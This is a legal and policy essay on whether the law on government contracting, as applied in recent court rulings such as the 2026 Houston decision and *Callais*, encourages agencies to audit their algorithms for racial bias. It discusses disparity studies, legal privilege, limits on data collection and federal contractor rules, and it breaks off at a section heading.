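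An auditor could test a scoring model in a similar way, by training many alternatives that never use race, predict as well as the current model and approve more Black applicants. If officials saw these alternatives and rejected them for no good reason, the audit would be evidence of discriminatory intent. This inference doesn't apply to an agency that never looked for alternatives, because it did not reject any. Alito was also describing how to prove that a state violated a voting statute, and a judge may demand more proof from a government that wants to use race. Still, the example shows that this Court will accept statistical evidence of discrimination about one identifiable decision.

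### Houston's program and its studies

Houston has set contracting goals for minority-owned firms since 1984, according to JURIST's *US federal judge strikes down Houston's race-based contracting program* (2026). Under the city code, the program is meant to reduce the lingering effects of past discrimination and open city contracts to minority-owned and women-owned firms, not to remedy any single violation of the Constitution.

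In *Landscape Consultants of Texas, Inc. v. City of Houston* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described how city departments could set a percentage goal for each contract. A contractor that was not minority-owned had to subcontract the whole percentage to minority-owned firms or convince city staff that it had made a good-faith effort to do so. A minority-owned contractor could do half of that share with its own workers. The city could suspend firms for up to five years if they failed to comply.

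The code also required the city to make its "best efforts" to review every five years whether the preferences were still necessary. Houston adopted a disparity study in 2006. It commissioned another in 2016, which consultants finished in 2020, but the city council never adopted it and gave no reason. In March 2023 the city hired MGT Consulting to do a third. Two landscaping companies sued that September, when the study supporting the program was 17 years old.

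MGT released its study in November 2024. Andres Bernal, the city's expert witness, testified that minority-owned firms received significantly less work than their availability would predict. He concluded that businesses in the local market were discriminating against them and that Houston was passively participating. However, *Houston Votes to Continue Race-Based City Contracting Program*, an article from the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, reports that the study found no significant disadvantage for Hispanic-owned and Asian-owned firms in construction and professional services. City officials at first proposed dropping those groups from the program in those sectors.

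In May 2025 the council adopted the study and revised the program. It kept every racial category, according to the court, and left most of its goals nearly unchanged. But it raised the goal for nonprofessional services, which include landscaping, from 11 to 19 percent. One of the plaintiffs, Landscape Consultants, had a five-year city contract worth $1.3 million, and its 11 percent goal came to $143,000. On a new contract of the same size, the goal would be $247,000. The day after the vote, the city warned the company by email that it could be suspended if it missed the goal on its existing contract.

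Gerald Thompson, who is white, owns both companies. They have about 50 employees, 95 percent of them from racial minorities, and get about 90 percent of their revenue from local governments.

The companies also sued the Midtown Management District, a public body that maintains parks and streets in part of the city. Its method was closer to a scoring algorithm, since it rated bids on a 100-point scale and gave minority-owned bidders up to 10 extra points. In 2022 Thompson's other company, Metropolitan, lost a $350,000 contract that it would have won with those points. The district had no disparity study of its own and conceded that it had no evidence of racial discrimination in its contracting.

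### The ruling and its weak points

At the trial, which began in December 2025, Bernal conceded that the MGT study had identified no specific instance of racial discrimination, past or present, that violated the Constitution or a statute. The study also had not identified any discriminatory act by anyone connected with the city's contracting. The city argued that this did not matter, because *Croson* governed the case and the Harvard ruling concerned the educational benefits of diversity.

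Judge David Hittner disagreed. He wrote that the Supreme Court had never limited its Harvard ruling to admissions and had just applied the same framework to voting districts in *Callais*. He told the parties that the question was new, and *US judge blocks Houston's minority contracting program* (Raymond, 2026) reports that he called his decision the first to apply the Harvard ruling to municipal contracting.

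The rest of the ruling followed from Houston's admissions that, in the previous five years, it had not identified a prime contract awarded because of discrimination, disciplined an official for discriminating, or found a constitutional or statutory violation in its purchasing. MGT produced its study after the Harvard ruling, but Hittner wrote that the study "neither searched for nor found" specific violations. He permanently barred the city and the district from running the racial parts of their programs. The parts for women-owned and small businesses survive because the companies had not challenged them.

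Hittner added that Houston would have lost under the Fifth Circuit's older cases too, because they also require "concrete, particularized discrimination". He said little to support this. The Fourth Circuit had upheld North Carolina's goals based on statistics and business owners' testimony, without requiring the state to prove that a particular contractor had broken the law.

Hittner's legal analysis also leaves out the passive participant theory, on which Bernal had based his conclusion. Houston's admissions were mostly about its own staff and contract awards, so they are little evidence of whether prime contractors excluded minority-owned subcontractors. Hittner does note that the city had not identified any contractor that did so. He also states that Houston had gathered no contemporary evidence of disparities, although his own findings describe the disparities in the 2024 study. An appeals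 court could send the case back for a closer look at that evidence.

Houston might still have lost if Hittner had examined its evidence more closely. The city did not update that evidence for more than a decade, and if Texas Scorecard is right, it kept preferences that its own study did not support. North Carolina had won partly by limiting help to groups whose disadvantage it could show. Because Hittner stopped once he found no compelling interest, he did not decide whether MGT's statistics were sound or the goals too high. A city with a current, careful study therefore cannot tell from his ruling what would happen if a judge weighed that study under *Croson*.

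The city said it was considering an appeal (FOX 26 Houston, *City of Houston's minority, woman, small business program ruled unconstitutional*), and the law firm Bradley (2026) reported that the Midtown district was considering one too. Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the companies, listed no appeal in its case timeline in late August 2026, a few days before the usual 30-day deadline (*Lawsuit filed challenging discrimination in city contracting*).

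A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court. Law360's *Landscape Consultants of Texas, Inc. v. Harris County, Texas* (2025) records a second suit by one of the companies, this time against Harris County, which contains Houston, and before a different judge. In *Harris County Attorney Kamin Defends County Program for Minority Businesses* (2026), the county's lawyer defended its program on the day Houston lost.

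### The federal programs

The largest federal programs no longer presume that minority business owners are disadvantaged. The Transportation Department's Disadvantaged Business Enterprise program helps small firms win federally funded highway, transit and airport work. Congress instructed the department to treat women and members of listed racial groups as disadvantaged unless someone showed otherwise. Appeals courts upheld the program under strict scrutiny in the years after *Adarand*.

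In September 2024 a federal judge in Kentucky blocked the use of the presumptions on contracts that two companies wanted to bid for. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Disadvantaged Business Enterprise Program and Disadvantaged Business Enterprise in Airport Concessions Program* (2025) summarizes the ruling, *Mid-America Milling*. The judge applied the Harvard case's list of two interests and found that the government had not shown that the department itself had discriminated against each group the presumptions covered. He also found that Congress had chosen the groups in a "scattershot" way and that the presumptions had no logical end point.

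The Justice Department told Congress in June 2025 that it would stop defending the presumptions, and in October the Transportation Department removed them by rule. Every applicant must now show disadvantage individually. States must also reassess the firms already in the program. *U.S. DOT Ready to Overhaul DBE Program*, a report from the road builders' association ARTBA, estimates that there are about 41,000 of them. Until a state finishes, the agencies there may not set goals on individual contracts. The rule also ended a requirement that agencies record the race and sex of bidders' owners, information a disparity study would use. The Congressional Research Service's *DOT Interim Final Rule on DBE Program* (2025) notes that the rule followed a settlement proposed in the Kentucky case. The judge had not approved that settlement when the rule took effect.

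The Small Business Administration's 8(a) program, which gives small disadvantaged firms access to federal contracts, went through a similar change. The law firm Peckar & Abramson traces it to *Ultima*, a Tennessee ruling in July 2023 that barred the agency from using its racial presumption. The Justice Department stopped defending that presumption in November 2025. The Small Business Administration's *Reforms to Remove SBA's 8(a) Program's Rebuttable Presumption of Social Disadvantage* (2026) proposed a replacement in June, and the agency adopted it in August.

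Under the final rule, a citizen of any race can qualify by identifying a government or private action that discriminated against their racial, ethnic or cultural group or favored another group. According to Schwabe's *SBA Finalizes New 8(a) Social Disadvantage Test*, the applicant must also certify membership in the group and show material harm. Under that wording, a white contractor could cite a program like Houston's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SBA Finalizes Rule Broadly Changing Social Disadvantage Requirements in 8(a) Program* (2026) adds that individually owned firms already in the program do not have to qualify again. The rule does not affect firms owned by tribes or Alaska Native corporations.

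These changes are weaker evidence of what the Constitution requires than their number suggests. The Trump administration had ordered agencies to end racial preferences, so it had policy reasons to stop defending them. A single trial judge decided each of *Mid-America Milling*, *Ultima* and *Nuziard* (a 2024 Texas ruling against a racial presumption at the Commerce Department). The Transportation Department also goes further than the Supreme Court. It would require "clear and individualized evidence" that a contract makes up for discrimination the recipient suffered, whereas the Court did not say in *Callais* that every beneficiary must be a victim.

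### Did the Court extend the contracting test or replace it?

*Callais* can be read as extending the contracting test to every remedial use of race without otherwise changing it. On this reading, Ho and Xiang chose the right line of cases in 2020. The Court quoted *Croson* and *Wygant* with approval and kept the strong-basis standard, which requires less than proof that someone broke the law. In *Croson*, O'Connor wrote for four justices that a court could infer discrimination from a significant gap between the number of qualified minority contractors and the number a city or its prime contractors used. The pages Alito cited in *Callais* include that passage.

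Some scholars had taken a similar view of the Harvard ruling. *Affirmative Action After SFFA* describes it as formally narrow because Chief Justice Roberts limited his holding to two universities' policies and did not overturn precedent. West-Faulcon (2024) urged universities to prepare defenses of affirmative action that don't rely on diversity. Both articles predate *Callais*.

On the alternative reading, a government must now name violations, which it cannot do with statistics alone. The order of the two conditions in *Callais* supports this reading. Alito required a government first to identify a specific instance of discrimination, and only then to have a strong basis in evidence that its remedy is necessary. Statistics can then help to show how large the remedy should be, but only after the government has identified what it is remedying. Hittner applied *Callais* this way, and the Kentucky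 judge had already read the Harvard ruling similarly.

Although the continuity reading better explains where the test came from, the named-violation reading fits its current wording more closely. If the Court had meant to keep *Croson* unchanged, it would have had no reason to replace "some specificity" with "specific instances". An agency planning a racial correction should expect a judge to ask for named violations, at least until an appeals court rules otherwise.

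It could still argue for a compromise in which the discriminatory event must be specific but the proof can be statistical. Alito's example of the computer-made maps supports this, because it concerns one state, one map and one decision. The argument suits software better than construction. A disparity study of a city's builders combines thousands of choices by hundreds of firms, while an audit can examine one model that one agency used between known dates, with a record of everyone it scored.

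### What an agency's audit would have to contain

| | Continuity reading | Named-violation reading |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Qualified people only, with separate results for each racial group | The same |
| Evidence of discrimination | A gap too large for chance that lawful factors do not explain, with testimony or records to support it | Particular decisions or practices, with who was responsible and when |
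| Evidence of illegality | Enough for a prima facie case | The law that each decision or practice broke, and the proof |
| Size of the correction | No larger than the unexplained gap | No larger than the harm those decisions caused |

An ordinary fairness audit covers the comparison and part of the evidence for the continuity reading, but almost nothing that the named-violation reading requires. For that, an auditor would have to examine complaints, disciplinary files, settlements and the agency's dealings with its vendors as well as the model's outputs. Houston could not produce these kinds of records.

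Suppose a public lender used to let loan officers override a credit score. Among applicants who scored above the cutoff, officers refused 120 of 400 Black applicants and 40 of 400 white applicants with similar scores. At the white refusal rate, they would have refused 80 fewer Black applicants. The gap is about seven standard deviations, so chance does not explain it. The lender later trained a new model on those decisions.

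On the continuity reading, that might well be a strong basis in evidence if some testimony supported it. On the named-violation reading, the lender has identified the office, the dates and the practice, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids refusing credit because of race. But the statistics cannot show which of the 120 refusals were unlawful. To find out, the auditor would need to read the files, compare applicants in similar circumstances and check what the officers wrote at the time.

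Many biased models have no such history. If the lender's model is biased only because an engineer chose a poor outcome to predict, nobody intended to discriminate, so the lender has not violated the Equal Protection Clause. It might still have violated a statute that forbids unjustified disparate impact. The Court's phrase "the Constitution or a statute" could cover that violation, but the Court has not said whether it does. *Callais* gives some reason for doubt, since Alito wrote that Congress cannot enforce the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting by prohibiting mere disparate impact.

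Even an agency that can identify its violations may no longer need a racial remedy. The lender could reopen all 160 refusals, compensate the people it had wronged and retrain its model without the officers' decisions. None of these steps sets different cutoffs by race, and narrow tailoring would require the lender to consider them first. It could defend separate cutoffs only if a gap remained that it could trace to the same violations and could not close another way.

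## Whether the contracting rule makes institutions examine themselves

The fourth premise of the contracting argument is that the rule will encourage governments to collect data and learn what their own policies do. Ho and Xiang expect this because a government may use a race-conscious remedy only if it has gathered evidence of discrimination, which it can do through disparity studies. Whether an institution responds this way depends on what happens to it after it finds such evidence.

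### When an audit pays

A small model shows what the claim assumes. An audit costs *c* and finds a disparity with probability *d*. A finding brings a benefit *b*, permission to correct the disparity, and an added liability *l*, because the people it harmed can use the finding in court. An institution that considers nothing else will audit if

*d*(*b* − *l*) > *c*

Take invented values of *d* = 0.4, *c* = 0.2 and *l* = 1.

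| When the law allows a correction | Average *b* | *d*(*b* − *l*) | Net value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| After every finding | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After one finding in ten | 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.52 |

If the law never allows a correction, the institution would refuse even a free audit. If the law allows a correction after every finding, the audit is worth its cost, which is a simplified version of Ho and Xiang's argument. But if it allows corrections after only a tenth of findings, the audit is almost as bad for the institution as when corrections are never allowed. With these values, the law has to allow corrections after more than three-quarters of findings before the audit is worth its cost. An institution therefore has little reason to audit itself if the remedy exists in principle but rarely survives in court.

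The model leaves out some good reasons to audit. Officials may want to treat people fairly, and a clean result is reassuring. If Kim is right that repairing a faulty variable is not a racial preference, an agency can do it without anyone's permission, so *b* is rarely zero for software. This reason to audit does not depend on the contracting cases. Also, *l* includes only the liability that the audit adds, which is small if a journalist or a plaintiff would have found the gap anyway.

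The model also treats *d* as a fact about the world. A government that chooses its own auditor can influence it.

### The studies that followed *Croson*

When the Supreme Court decided *Croson* in 1989, state and local governments had at least 234 programs for minority-owned firms, and one estimate was ten times higher. According to *Hanging by Yarns* (Hanson 2003), some governments gave up their programs, in some cases because a study would have cost too much. Many others paid for studies, spending at least $55 million on more than 140 of them by about 2000. An article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, later put the total at over 600 studies and roughly $300 million, or about half a million dollars each.

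Taxpayers paid for disparity studies, and private consultants wrote most of them. Well-known academics and a large accounting firm wrote some of the early ones, but governments came to prefer consultants who had already produced such studies and defended them in court. Six small firms produced about 70 percent of the studies, according to Minding the Campus' *The Demise of Disparity Studies?* (2024).

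The studies' official purpose was close to what Ho and Xiang describe. Governments commissioned them to learn whether contractors were underusing minority-owned firms and whether a race-conscious program would be legally defensible (Minority Business Development Agency, 2017). Richmond had not known how many qualified minority-owned firms were in its market, but after *Croson*, hundreds of governments paid for such a count.

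Courts were reluctant to second-guess Congress. According to the Federalist Society article, federal officials commissioned only one disparity study of their own in the three decades after *Croson*, in the late 1990s, and relied mostly on other governments' work. By contrast, the Justice Department's *The Compelling Interest to Remedy the Effects of Discrimination in Federal Contracting*, a survey from the Biden administration, lists 189 recent studies from 34 states and the District of Columbia. So governments produced much more evidence where judges insisted on it, which is probably the best support for the claim about incentives.

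Pressure from judges also improved the methods. Ian Ayres, the law professor who helped design the federal study, described this change in his testimony, which the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights published in 2006 as *Disparity Studies as Evidence of Discrimination in Federal Contracting*. Early consultants counted every minority-owned firm as available. After courts rejected this, consultants tried to count only qualified firms. The federal study went further by using each firm's age and payroll to estimate how much work it could handle.

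In 2005 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found Washington State's evidence of discrimination too crude. Disadvantaged firms were 11.17 percent of the state's contractors and received 9 percent of the money on contracts without goals, but the state had not considered whether those firms were smaller or newer. States in the circuit then commissioned their own studies. California limited its program to the groups for which its consultants had found discrimination, leaving out Hispanic-owned firms, and the same court upheld it. La Noue reports that Idaho, Montana and Nevada stopped setting goals on individual contracts after receiving their results.

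Montana is a doubtful example of self-examination, however. Its transportation department paid $648,783 for a study and set goals based on the consultant's figures, even though it could not reconcile them with its own records. When a guardrail contractor sued, neither the consultant nor her statistician could produce the data. The state abandoned the goals in 2018 as part of a settlement that cost it about $485,000.

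### Looking for bias and looking for a particular answer

*Croson* gave governments some incentive to assess disparities accurately, whatever the result. It also gave them some incentive to find a disparity, because a government that finds none has paid for a study and lost its program.

In the model, a government might be able to hire a consultant who finds a disparity 95 percent of the time instead of one who finds it 40 percent of the time. If every finding leads to permission, that choice raises the net value of the study from 0.20 to 0.75. The government therefore gains from hiring the first consultant unless judges check the work closely enough to withhold permission when the finding is weak.

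George La Noue has long argued that governments bought studies for this reason. He told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights in 2005 that state and local governments had created more than 180 studies "to justify, create or maintain" their programs. He has also described many studies as legal briefs for the programs and as insurance against lawsuits. La Noue had testified for challengers in cases from nine places, so he was not a neutral observer, but he had also advised several cities and states on how to carry out or monitor their studies.

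Some officials said openly that they wanted their studies to find disparities. Hanson quotes a Miami vice mayor who complained to consultants that the purpose of their study was "for you to prove that there was a disparity in minority hiring". In 1991, the accounting firm KPMG Peat Marwick reported that Miami-Dade County was underusing firms owned by white women but not Black- or Hispanic-owned firms. Miami's mayor said, "We never should have done it", and KPMG soon stopped doing such studies. The Los Angeles City Council rejected a study that found underuse of Hispanic-owned firms but not of Black-owned ones. Houston's council later kept preferences that its own study reportedly did not support.

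The most detailed account of an unchecked study comes from Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis. The county paid Mason Tillman Associates $310,000 for a 300-page report with 107 tables. It then paid the firm another $60,000 to help rewrite the county's purchasing rules, and enacted the preferences the firm recommended. When contractors sued, the county admitted that it had never seen the underlying data. The official who monitored compliance with the goals was asked under oath whether the conclusions were accurate and answered, "But I pray they're accurate." Mason Tillman defied a subpoena for the data, and a court held it in contempt. The county settled in 2020, paid $331,959 and promised never to rely on the study again.

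But the study's conclusion may have been right, even if the county had a bad reason for commissioning it. The county hired a different firm, Griffin & Strong, to start over, and according to ENR's *Will the Supreme Court Soon Undermine Minority Contractor Programs?*, that firm also found that minority-owned contractors were underused.

Consultants rarely reported finding no disparities. Mason Tillman, which wrote about a third of all studies, told Shelby County that it had found disparities in 139 of its 140 studies. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because each study includes many comparisons. A consultant who examines four racial groups in four kinds of contracting makes 16 comparisons. If each had a one-in-five chance of falling below the usual threshold of 80 in a perfectly fair market, and the comparisons were independent, consultants would still find at least one disparity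 in 97 percent of studies.

The share of individual comparisons that fall below the threshold is more informative. The Justice Department summarizes a federal review of 100 studies in which that share was over 78 percent. That is far more than chance would produce, but about a fifth of the comparisons showed no substantial disparity, so consultants did not always get the result their clients wanted for every group.

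Judges examined the statistics more closely after 1995, when federal trial courts began to strike down programs because of flaws in the studies. They disagreed about whether governments had to verify testimony. A judge in Florida warned that business owners with a stake in a preference may see events in a way that justifies it, and wanted consultants to investigate their stories. The Tenth Circuit held that Denver did not have to corroborate its witnesses' testimony. *Anecdotes as Evidence*, another Federalist Society article, notes that studies rarely name the people they quote, so a government cannot easily check their accounts. A government also has no legal reason to pay for verification where courts accept unverified stories.

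### What the pooled studies show

If consultants tailored results to their clients, some firms might find larger gaps than others. Constance Citro, a statistician at the National Academy of Sciences, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that the Urban Institute, a research group, had tested for this in its 1997 analysis and found that the choice of firm made no difference. But this test could not detect a bias that all the firms shared. *Disparity Studies* (Lungu, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked at 54 cities and nine consulting firms and found that the studies tend to copy one another's form, so a shared bias is a real possibility.

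A 2024 analysis by the White House Council of Economic Advisers offers better evidence in the studies' favor. It combined two collections of studies. The Urban Institute's contained 58, chosen from 95, on contracts awarded between 1977 and 1994, and the other contained 205 on contracts from 2001 to 2019. The average disparity index, expressed as a ratio where 1 means parity, was 0.82 in the early collection, 0.72 for 2001 to 2013, and 0.53 for 2014 to 2019.

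The decline is probably smaller than these averages suggest. When the economists followed the same consultants over time, to hold the methods constant, they estimated a decline of 4.3 points a decade. Much of the recent drop may therefore come from changes in who did the studies and where.

The economists then tested whether the gaps were larger in places with more racial bias, as they would be if discrimination caused them. They measured bias with local scores on the Implicit Association Test, which records how quickly people connect positive words with different racial groups. Ratios averaged 0.94 in the places with the least measured bias, 0.69 in the middle and 0.56 in the places with the most. Adjusting for local education, population and the share of available firms with minority owners did not weaken the pattern. Contracts with goals for disadvantaged firms had an average ratio of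 1.17, which is not statistically different from parity, compared with 0.75 for contracts without goals. This difference was large only in places with more bias.

If consultants had invented the disparities, their results would not have followed a measure of bias they did not collect. The near-parity in the least biased places also suggests that some clients received unwelcome numbers. But the pattern would look the same if every consultant exaggerated by the same amount. The economists had no data on individual firms' size and experience, which contractors usually argue about in court, and they conceded that they could not rule out other explanations. They also worked for an administration that was defending racial preferences in contracting.

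These results make it hard to dismiss the studies as worthless, but they do not show that *Croson* led the right governments to examine themselves. The governments that bought studies were mostly those that already had a program or wanted one. A city whose officials had no interest in helping minority-owned firms gained nothing from a study, however much its contractors discriminated.

### The problem of confession

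A finding strong enough to justify a racial remedy is also evidence against the institution that makes it, because a strong basis in evidence has to approach a prima facie case that someone broke the law. Justice O'Connor worried in *Wygant* about employers caught between two sets of plaintiffs, and the Ninth Circuit returned to the problem in 1991. As Hanson describes the ruling, a city with evidence of its own part in discrimination might wait for better proof before acting, and might violate the Constitution by waiting. The court therefore let a city adopt a program on some evidence and add more once someone sued. Other appeals courts refused to allow this, and the Supreme Court later insisted on evidence gathered beforehand, which favors their position. A city must therefore gather most of the evidence against itself before it has any protection.

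Ho and Xiang's list of limitations omits this problem. They cite the Supreme Court's praise for employers who correct discrimination voluntarily, but that does not protect an employer from legal claims by the people it discriminated against.

In contracting, the problem was milder than it sounds because, according to the Federalist Society article, disparity studies never identify a specific contract, official or firm involved in discrimination. Naming a culprit would raise the question of why the government had not already punished it. Shelby County's study supported goals of 28 percent for Black-owned subcontractors on construction work, but the county admitted that it could not identify a single instance of discrimination in its contracting over ten years. The passive participant theory also helped because it let a city blame private builders.

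Minority contractors hardly ever used the studies against the governments that paid for them. The Federalist Society article identifies only one successful suit by minority or women contractors against a government, brought in Milwaukee by Hispanic and Native American business owners whom the city had left out of its program. According to the article, this suggests that there was little discrimination to prove. It may equally be that a study that names no one is little use to a plaintiff. Either way, governments faced almost no added liability. If *l* falls from 1 to 0.1 in the model, the study breaks even when permission follows three findings in ten, instead of three in four.

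That low liability is disappearing. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit held that a government needs evidence of a specific episode of past intentional discrimination in which it played a role. The 2026 Houston ruling likewise rejected a study because it identified no violation. An institution that meets such a test has proved much of its victims' case against it. Minding the Campus predicted in 2024 that governments would be reluctant to pay for studies that find them guilty. In the model, the stricter reading raises *l* and makes *b* harder to obtain.

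An agency that audits its own software faces more legal risk than a city that studies its builders, because the agency made the decisions itself and has a list of the people affected. In the invented lending example, loan officers refused 120 qualified Black applicants, about 80 more than they would have refused at the rate for white applicants. An audit documenting this would give all 120 their main evidence for a lawsuit. No audit finding would allow the lender to use a lower cutoff for future Black applicants, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids separate cutoffs. The lender still has a reason to investigate, because it can retrain the model and compensate the people it wronged, but the contracting cases don't strengthen that reason.

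### Whether an institution can keep its audit private

An institution can reduce its liability by keeping an audit from plaintiffs. If its lawyers order the audit to help them give legal advice, attorney-client privilege may protect their communications about it. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A plaintiff who cannot obtain the report can still demand the scores and decisions and hire a statistician to analyze them.

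Some judges have recognized a privilege for candid self-criticism. In *Banks v. Lockheed-Georgia Co.* (1971), a federal trial court let an aircraft manufacturer withhold an internal team's report on the company's equal employment efforts, reasoning that disclosure would discourage companies from examining themselves honestly. The company still had to hand over the facts and statistics the team had used. Appeals courts have mostly declined to adopt this privilege, so an institution cannot count on it.

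Congress created a narrower protection for lenders in 1996. A lender that tests its own compliance with fair lending law can keep the results privileged if it corrects any likely violations. But the test must generate new information, as when a bank sends Black and white testers to ask about the same loan. Statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify, which excludes most audits of credit models.

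An institution can lower *l* by keeping its audit private, but it then gives up *b*, the reward that Ho and Xiang say the contracting cases offer. A government that cites its audit to defend a racial remedy has to let the other side examine it, and a lender loses the self-test privilege if it uses the results in its own defense. Privilege mainly helps an institution that plans to fix its model privately with race-neutral changes. Public agencies are less able to keep audits private because open-records laws often apply to their reports.

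### When the auditor has no data on race

An auditor can't compare racial groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to which. But Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about race when people apply for car loans, credit cards and other consumer credit. The idea is that a lender can't discriminate on the basis of something it doesn't know. The Federal Reserve considered letting lenders collect the information voluntarily but decided against it in 2003, partly because lenders might misuse it.

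Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many of them to report the answers with their decisions. As a result, an outside researcher can measure racial gaps in mortgage approvals, while a bank's own staff may be unable to measure them in its credit card approvals. The staff can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors in these estimates can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Regulation B does let a lender ask about race for a self-test that meets the conditions for the privilege.

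Mortgage lenders started recording race because Congress and regulators ordered them to, not because a court offered them a remedy. This contrast matters for the claim about incentives. Permission to correct a bias also does little for a lender that is not allowed to collect the data needed to detect it, since the restriction raises the cost of an audit and makes its result less certain.

Outside credit, many companies lack demographic data for a mixture of reasons. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), by Andrus, Spitzer, Brown and Alice Xiang, is based on interviews with 38 people working in or near algorithmic fairness. Many could not get the demographic data they thought they needed. Some had no access to personal data at all, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and use it to test for discrimination. The obstacles included privacy, consent and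 the difficulty of defining racial categories, as well as law. The interviews support Ho and Xiang's concern that institutions often do not look, but they cannot show how many companies avoid the data to escape liability.

### The duty under Executive Order 11246

For about sixty years, the federal government required its contractors to examine their own employment practices. President Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in 1965. Foley & Lardner's *Federal Contractors Continue to Be Haunted by the Ghost of EO 11246* explains that regulations under the order required affirmative action plans and allowed the Labor Department to check contractors' compliance.

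Under the later version of the regulations, a company with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each of its establishments and update it every year. It sorted its jobs into groups and counted the women and minorities in each. Then it estimated what share of the qualified people it could recruit or promote were women or minorities. If their share of a job group was lower than one would reasonably expect from that estimate, the company set a goal for future hiring. It also had to look for racial and sex disparities in hiring, promotion and pay. For example, if 20 percent of the qualified machinists in a region were Black but only 8 percent of a contractor's machinists were, the contractor would set a goal of 20 percent and look for the reasons for the gap.

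The comparison resembles a disparity study, but contractors had to make it regardless of what they expected to find or whether they wanted a racial preference. The regulations also stated that a contractor's decision that it needed a goal was neither a finding nor an admission of discrimination. Goals could not be quotas and did not justify preferring a less qualified applicant.

A duty to audit adds a penalty for not auditing, *p*, to the model, so auditing is worthwhile if *d*(*b* − *l*) + *p* > *c*. With the same invented values and no racial correction allowed, the contractor will audit if the penalty is more than 0.6. If the rule about admissions reduces *l* from 1 to 0.25, a penalty above 0.3 is enough. An institution can therefore have a good reason to audit even if it gains nothing from a finding.

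Evidence suggests that the system changed how employers hired. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), by the economist Conrad Miller, estimates the order's effect using differences in when workplaces came under it. Five years after a workplace first became subject to the order, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after coverage ended. Miller argues that this was partly because employers had found better ways to screen applicants and kept using them.

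That is close to what Ho and Xiang hope an audit will do. But contractors also faced goals, inspections and the possible loss of government business, so the study cannot isolate the effect of self-analysis. Among large employers, federal contractors show smaller racial gaps in callbacks to otherwise similar applicants than other employers do, although contractors may differ from them in ways unrelated to the order.

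The Labor Department paused enforcement after the revocation in January 2025, according to SHRM's *DOL Rolls Back Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Rules*. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the remaining rules on October 26, 2026, including the requirement for written affirmative action programs (Crowell & Moring, *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*). The office's regulations containing the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths comparison for hiring tests, were also removed, according to HR Daily Advisor's *DOL Guts OFCCP Regulations*.

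Lawyers disagree about whether contractors may continue the analysis voluntarily. One law firm's summary, *Final Rules Dismantle Civil Rights Protections*, says the rescission effectively bars employers from analyzing their workforce by race or sex and from checking for underrepresentation. Wacker, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Federal Contractors Gain Some Compliance Relief as DOL Eliminates EO 11246 Regulations*, say only that contractors no longer have to write the plans. The milder reading is more convincing, because repealing a duty to measure something does not make measuring it illegal. But cautious companies may stop the analysis if their lawyers are telling them it is illegal.

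### How certification changes the risk

The order that revoked the old system also requires federal contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate federal antidiscrimination law, and to agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. A false certification can violate the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses and a whistleblower can receive a share.

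The Justice Department began using that statute against diversity programs through its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative, which it launched in May 2025. In August 2026 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte agreed to pay $21.5 million to resolve allegations of employment discrimination, according to the Justice Department's *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5M to resolve racial bias claims* that the defense contractor agreed to its settlement in November, over allegations that an internal bonus program discriminated against white workers. Private whistleblowers started both cases, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role* warn contractors that enforcement can start with someone inside the company.

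When a company audits its software, the legal danger comes from what managers do after reading the results. Suppose an audit shows that a contractor's software rejects Black applicants at a higher rate, and a manager responds by offering recruiters a bonus for closing the gap. An employee could take the audit and the bonus plan to a lawyer as proof that the company knew it was using race. If the manager had instead removed a faulty variable, the company could use the same audit to help explain an innocent decision.

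A contractor that refuses to look is not safe either, because the False Claims Act treats deliberate ignorance of the truth as knowledge. If it suspects that one of its programs is unlawful, it has good reason to investigate before it certifies. But this encourages audits that look for preferences the government might challenge. A contractor has less reason than before to search for disparities that harm minority workers. No one penalizes it for skipping that search, a race-conscious correction could cost it millions, and the workers can still sue under Title VII if they learn what it found. Setting aside race-neutral repairs, its position is the one in the first row of the table, but without the penalty that once outweighed its losses.

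Some of the government bodies for which Ho and Xiang wrote face the same pressure. An executive order of March 26, 2026 prohibits "racially discriminatory" diversity activities by federal contractors, including states that hold federal contracts. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C. have sued to block it, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*. Unless they succeed, a state agency with a federal contract may have to defend a racial correction to its software both to a judge applying *Croson* and to the federal officials who pay the agency.

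## Tracing an algorithm's bias to the institution that uses it

The last premise of the contracting argument is that an institution can identify how much of a bias its own conduct caused and correct that part. Suppose a state agency's screening software approves 60 percent of white applicants and 48 percent of Black applicants, a gap of 12 percentage points. To decide how large a racial correction to make, the agency must estimate what the gap would be today if it had never discriminated. If the answer is 7 points, its own conduct accounts for the other 5. The agency has to infer the 7 from other evidence, because nobody can observe a history in which it didn't discriminate.

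An ordinary audit measures a disparity without identifying who caused it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that fairness researchers ask whether there is discrimination but leave open "who discriminated?" and what today's decision-maker owes as a result. Ho and Xiang concede that current causal methods do not separate one institution's responsibility from another's, though they consider these methods a step in that direction.

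### How causal methods split a gap

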